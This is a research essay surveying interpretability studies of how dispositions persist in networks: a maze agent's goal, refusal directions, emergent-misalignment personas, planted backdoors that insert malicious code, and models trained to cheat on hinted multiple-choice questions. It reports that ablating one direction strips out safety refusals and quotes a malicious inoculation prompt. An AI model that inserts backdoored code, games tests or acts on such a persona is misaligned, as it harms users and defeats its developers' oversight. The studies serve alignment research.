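In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found parts of a network that represent a goal. The network guides an agent through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. Using three distances in the maze, they could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent seems to have two goals, and the layout of the maze influences which one it pursues.

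The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that works somewhat like a map. Eleven of them visibly track the cheese. To check that the agent uses these eleven channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork between its two goals changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

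Mini and colleagues call this representation redundant. It is certainly distributed, but the fact that eleven channels carry the same information does not show that the agent could still find the cheese without some of them. Testing that would require disabling some channels. The main experiments instead gave the channels false information, and altering one channel was often enough to mislead the agent. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 could make it ignore the real cheese and go to the place in the maze corresponding to that activation, even though the other ten channels were unedited.

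Moving the real cheese influenced the agent more than any of these edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. These could be backups, or they could contribute all the time. They presumably all rely on earlier layers that detect the cheese in the image, so damage to those layers could disable them together.

The agent can also lose this goal and stay competent. Mini and colleagues calculated how cheese in the maze changes the agent's activations, then subtracted that change. The agent then often behaved as if there were no cheese and headed for the top right. It could still find its way through the maze, so a test of navigation alone would not have detected the loss.

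### Refusals that share a direction

Refusal is probably the most closely studied disposition in language models. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, build on a finding by Arditi and colleagues from 2024. Removing one direction from the residual stream makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it can make the model refuse harmless ones. Removing a direction r of length 1 from an activation x gives

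x − (x · r) r

With x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), for instance, the result is (0, 4).

Joad and colleagues removed the direction at every layer, which also erases the output of any backup component that writes in the same direction. Refusal may therefore still have backups, but they must depend largely on that direction, so removing it disables them too.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported cones of up to five dimensions in every model it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Each cone contains every direction formed by adding a few basic directions in non-negative amounts, and all of these directions strengthen refusal. An extra direction protects refusal only if the model keeps refusing after another is removed. If removing any one of them stops refusals, a model with five directions has more weak points than a model with one.

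Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. Some concern harmful requests, while others concern requests that lack necessary information or ask for something the model can't do. In Gemma 2, the directions for different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles.

Removing the direction for harmful requests nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in four other groups, such as incomplete ones. These other refusals evidently depend partly on mechanisms of their own. Those mechanisms did not restore the safety refusals, so they look more like separate parts than backups. A single direction calculated from all 11 kinds of refusal was enough to suppress refusals broadly. Joad and colleagues also found internal features that many kinds of refusal share, which could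 be a common point of failure.

None of this measures self-repair directly. A suitable test would disable the components that normally produce a refusal and then look for others that contribute more, because backups can be almost invisible in an intact model, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* found for names. The test would also have to distinguish components that take over producing the refusal from components that only oppose it less. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* cites Oskin's survey of 18 models, in which the total push against the predicted token was typically seven times the push in its favor. With that much opposition, some of it could easily weaken after an ablation and look like repair.

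### A misaligned persona that survived three edits

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. In a single-author study, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for what carries this disposition in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has about 14 billion weights.

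Nadaf had the model read identical responses after two descriptions of the speaker, one as reckless and one as cautious. Because the responses were the same, the differences in activations should reflect how the model represents the speaker. In each of four domains, the main differences spanned four dimensions of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream. The four subspaces had an overlap score of 0.513, while random subspaces would score about 0.0008. The model had this shared structure before any training on bad advice.

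Nadaf then tested whether the structure causes misalignment. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona subspace blocked in the activations | 0.0% |
| The same, with a random subspace blocked | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning of selected weights | 26.7% |
| The same, with the persona subspace removed from the weight updates | 26.6% |
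| No fine-tuning, with the persona subspace added to the activations | up to 45.4% |

Blocking the subspace throughout training prevented misalignment completely, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, and its score for giving it fell from 0.902 to zero. The intervention may therefore have removed the model's ability to represent a reckless speaker at all. Nadaf did not run the test that could distinguish this from removing misalignment.

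Removing the subspace after training was much less effective. When Nadaf removed it from the activations of an already misaligned model while it generated text, misalignment fell by 36%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 52%. The remaining misalignment could depend on other routes through the network, which would be a form of redundancy. But the removal may also have been too weak, and this experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

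Nadaf also tried three edits to the weights, without retraining, and the disposition remained after each one. One was meant to remove the disposition while keeping the ability to portray a bad character, but it weakened that ability at least as much as it weakened the disposition. Another subtracted the persona's share of the weight changes from fine-tuning, which was only 0.3% of the total, and this did not reduce misalignment.

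The third edit changed the matrices that write to the residual stream to stop them writing into the persona subspace. Nadaf then added the persona signal back in increasing doses. The misaligned tendency returned at a dose of 0.15, the same as in the unedited model. When Nadaf measured the persona subspace again, about 97% of it lay within the region the edit was supposed to have cleared.

Nadaf attributes the signal's return without any training to edits that missed their target, a simpler explanation than self-repair. All three edits used the same method to translate the activation subspace into weight directions, and those directions overlapped with the direction of misalignment only about as much as chance would predict. Fine-tuning had concentrated its changes about a hundred times more strongly in another set of weight directions, which Nadaf did not edit after training. An edit that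 misses the relevant weights leaves a disposition intact whether or not the disposition has backups. Establishing self-repair would require showing that an edit removed the signal at one layer and that later layers restored it.

The evidence from these edits is also less direct than the percentages in the table. Nadaf measured how strongly the edited models preferred prewritten misaligned answers to aligned ones, and did not have a judge rate answers the models wrote themselves.

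### Steep directions around the persona

Nadaf found that the summed curvature of the loss along the weight directions that carry the persona was 6.92 times that of a matched set of random directions. A few steep directions accounted for most of it. By the formula for small random noise, noise of equal size would raise the loss about seven times as much in the persona directions as in the random ones. If redundancy gave the persona an unusually wide basin, one might instead expect the loss to be flat along the directions that carry it.

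This counts against a flat basin, but it doesn't rule out copies, because redundancy can produce steep directions as well as flat ones. Curvature near the model also doesn't show how far the weights can move before a misaligned model becomes aligned. Nadaf took these weight directions from three published misaligned models and did not measure how they relate to the activation subspace used for blocking.

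The disposition could withstand rounding and still be easy to train away, since training can follow steep directions that random noise mostly misses. Nadaf did not test rounding or noise on the weights. The closest measurements are of refusals and deliberate underperformance. Refusals stayed stable within a safety basin and failed abruptly outside it, while noise sometimes disrupted deliberate underperformance. Neither result shows how much random damage a goal can withstand.

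### Backdoors that fail together

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model take a particular action when a trigger appears in its input. Researchers who plant a backdoor know exactly which behavior should disappear.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) report in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* that a single direction in activation space captures most of a backdoor's behavior. Knowing the trigger, they edited the weights in the middle and later layers so that these layers no longer wrote in that direction. Without any retraining, this reduced the success rate of attacks that made the model insert malicious code to 0%. The edit evidently left no working backup of those backdoors.

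Nadaf's third edit used the same principle but failed. This may be because Kim and colleagues derived their direction from the planted behavior, while Nadaf derived the subspace from the model before it became misaligned.

The backdoor direction overlapped with directions involved in refusal, so simply removing it made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. Kim and colleagues therefore designed an edit that leaves four refusal directions unchanged. A two-dimensional example with one refusal direction shows how it works. Suppose that the backdoor direction is b = (0.6, 0.8), the refusal direction is (1, 0), and a component writes w = (1, 1). The part of b at right angles to refusal is u = (0, 0.8). The edit replaces w with

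w − (b · w) u / (length of u)² = (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0, 0.8) / 0.64 = (1, −0.75)

The new vector has no backdoor part, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, and its refusal part is still 1. Removing b in the ordinary way would give (0.16, −0.12) and reduce the refusal part by 84%. So two dispositions that share a direction can be damaged together, even if several components support each one.

Often nobody knows the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense for this case on Qwen3-8B. A defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. When the first left a trace, the old trigger most often set off the new action. Training away the second backdoor then removed almost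 all of these remaining traces.

Huang and colleagues also planted two to four backdoors in the same model. Later fine-tuning on an unrelated backdoor erased each of them only about 36% of the time. If three backdoors were erased independently at that rate, the chance that at least one left a trace would be 1 − 0.36³, or about 95%. At the erasure rate for backdoors planted alone, it would be 82%. But much of the additional survival was partial or led to a different action. The backdoors also had different triggers or actions, so they were not redundant copies of one disposition.

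The backdoors were much less durable when the researchers targeted one of them. Training away one known backdoor cut the success rates of 52 of 60 others to below 5%. The backdoors apparently shared enough machinery that most of them failed together.

Part of a backdoor can survive after the harmful action stops. In one version of the defense, Huang and colleagues trained models to announce the trigger and decline to act on it. The models stopped taking the harmful action but still recognized the trigger every time. Another model no longer responded to its original trigger, but traces of recognition remained in its intermediate layers. These might make it easier for later training to restore the backdoor.

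### Situations that later training misses

A disposition can persist in the situations that set it off while ordinary tests find nothing. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on ordinary helpful conversations, either mixed together or one after the other. They then asked open-ended questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the question resemble the coding data:

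| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned without the instruction | Misaligned with it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code in the mix | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code in the mix | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing in harmless data hid the misalignment when the cue was absent, but much of it remained when the cue was present. Training on harmless data afterward worked much better. With the cue, only four answers in 1,000 were misaligned, though that was still about ten times the rate without it.

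Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior expected, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Instructions unlike this one could later bring out misalignment, even harmless ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI."

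These results can be explained without redundancy. Training mostly changes what a model does on inputs like those in the training data. If a cue never appears there, training puts no direct pressure on the behavior it triggers. Dubiński and colleagues measured only behavior, so their results don't show whether redundancy also contributed.

A rarely used disposition may well have no backup. If compensation develops as a by-product of correcting frequent predictions, there is little reason to expect it for a behavior that almost never occurs. Rounding or pruning the weights could easily damage such a disposition, even though it could survive long training that never evokes it.

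### How long a suppressed behavior stays away

The evidence on whether later training restores an unwanted behavior comes mainly from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a particular fault. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. After this training, the hint made the model abandon a correct answer for the hinted one 70.3% of the time, compared with 26.1% for the original model.

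The researchers suppressed the cheating in several ways. Supervised training showed the model good answers. A form of reinforcement learning called GRPO sampled several answers to each question and rewarded the correct ones. Their own method, PEARL, adds a further exercise to GRPO, in which the model starts partway through a cheating answer and earns a reward for recovering. They then trained the suppressed models further, either on unrelated reasoning problems or on new examples of cheating:

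| Suppression method | Cheating after suppression | After 6,000 reasoning examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

After supervised training suppressed the cheating, unrelated training nearly doubled the cheating rate, to 11.1%. That is well below the original model's 26.1%, so the planted habit may not have returned. The unrelated training may instead have weakened an unusually strong resistance to hints.

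He and colleagues also studied a version of the model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. Supervised training reduced this rate to 3.8%, and PEARL, used after a short round of supervised training, reduced it to 1.0%. Unrelated reasoning problems did not bring the misalignment back. After 18,000 further examples of insecure code, the rate rose to 14.8% in the model given only supervised training but stayed below 2% in the one trained with PEARL.

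To attribute any of this regrowth to surviving weights, researchers need a control that was never misaligned. He and colleagues report results for a "base organism" that seems to be such a control, although the label is ambiguous. According to one of their judges, its misalignment rose from 1.4% to 30.3% over the 18,000 examples. By the same judge's scores, the supervised model was at 13.3% and the PEARL model at 0.5%. If the base organism had never been misaligned, both suppressed models were harder to misalign than it was, so the comparison would provide no evidence that remnants of the old disposition made retraining easier.

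PEARL seems to make suppression durable by training the model on it in more situations, including after the model has begun to misbehave. He and colleagues tested only the models' behavior, so it is unknown whether this training creates spare copies inside the network. PEARL was also not always more durable than supervised suppression, which withstood 2,000 new cheating examples better in the smaller Qwen3-4B.

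When the training data still reward a behavior, blocking one route to it may cause training to produce another. Nadaf describes two earlier attempts to penalize misalignment during fine-tuning. In one, by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, the misalignment re-emerged during a second pass through the data. In the other, by Runjin Chen and colleagues, the model came to represent the unwanted trait along different directions. This can happen even if the model had no spare route beforehand, because training can create one. Nadaf's complete block did not fail in this way during a second pass, but it had also prevented the narrow behavior that the data rewarded.

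### Good dispositions and bad ones

Repair mechanisms preserve whatever training made useful, so they could protect honesty or a habit of refusing dangerous requests as readily as an unwanted goal. A model that refuses in thousands of different contexts has had far more chances to develop backups for refusing than for a goal it has acted on a few times. Methods that make a disposition durable also work on both good and harmful ones, and He and colleagues warn that someone could instead use theirs to make a harmful behavior harder to remove.

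An unwanted goal is more worrying if it also improves performance during training. If a model earned rewards by pursuing such a goal, training would have strengthened the same computations as it would for a good goal, and those computations might have acquired the same backups. Developers would then have to overcome that redundancy without damaging the abilities that also depend on it.

None of these experiments measures self-repair of a goal that a model formed on its own. Researchers planted the backdoors and the cheating, and developers train models to refuse on purpose. The broad misalignment was not in the training data, but it appeared after short fine-tuning runs that researchers designed to produce it. Deeb and Roger suspected that facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to remove than those learned in pretraining. If the same is true of dispositions, experiments that instill them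 by fine-tuning could understate how well protected goals would be after long training.

The maze agent comes closest to the missing case, since nobody meant to teach it to prefer the top-right corner. Its network has only 3.5 million weights, so a direct test is feasible. Researchers could identify the channels that produce this preference, disable them in mazes where the agent normally heads for the corner, and measure whether other channels begin to steer it there.
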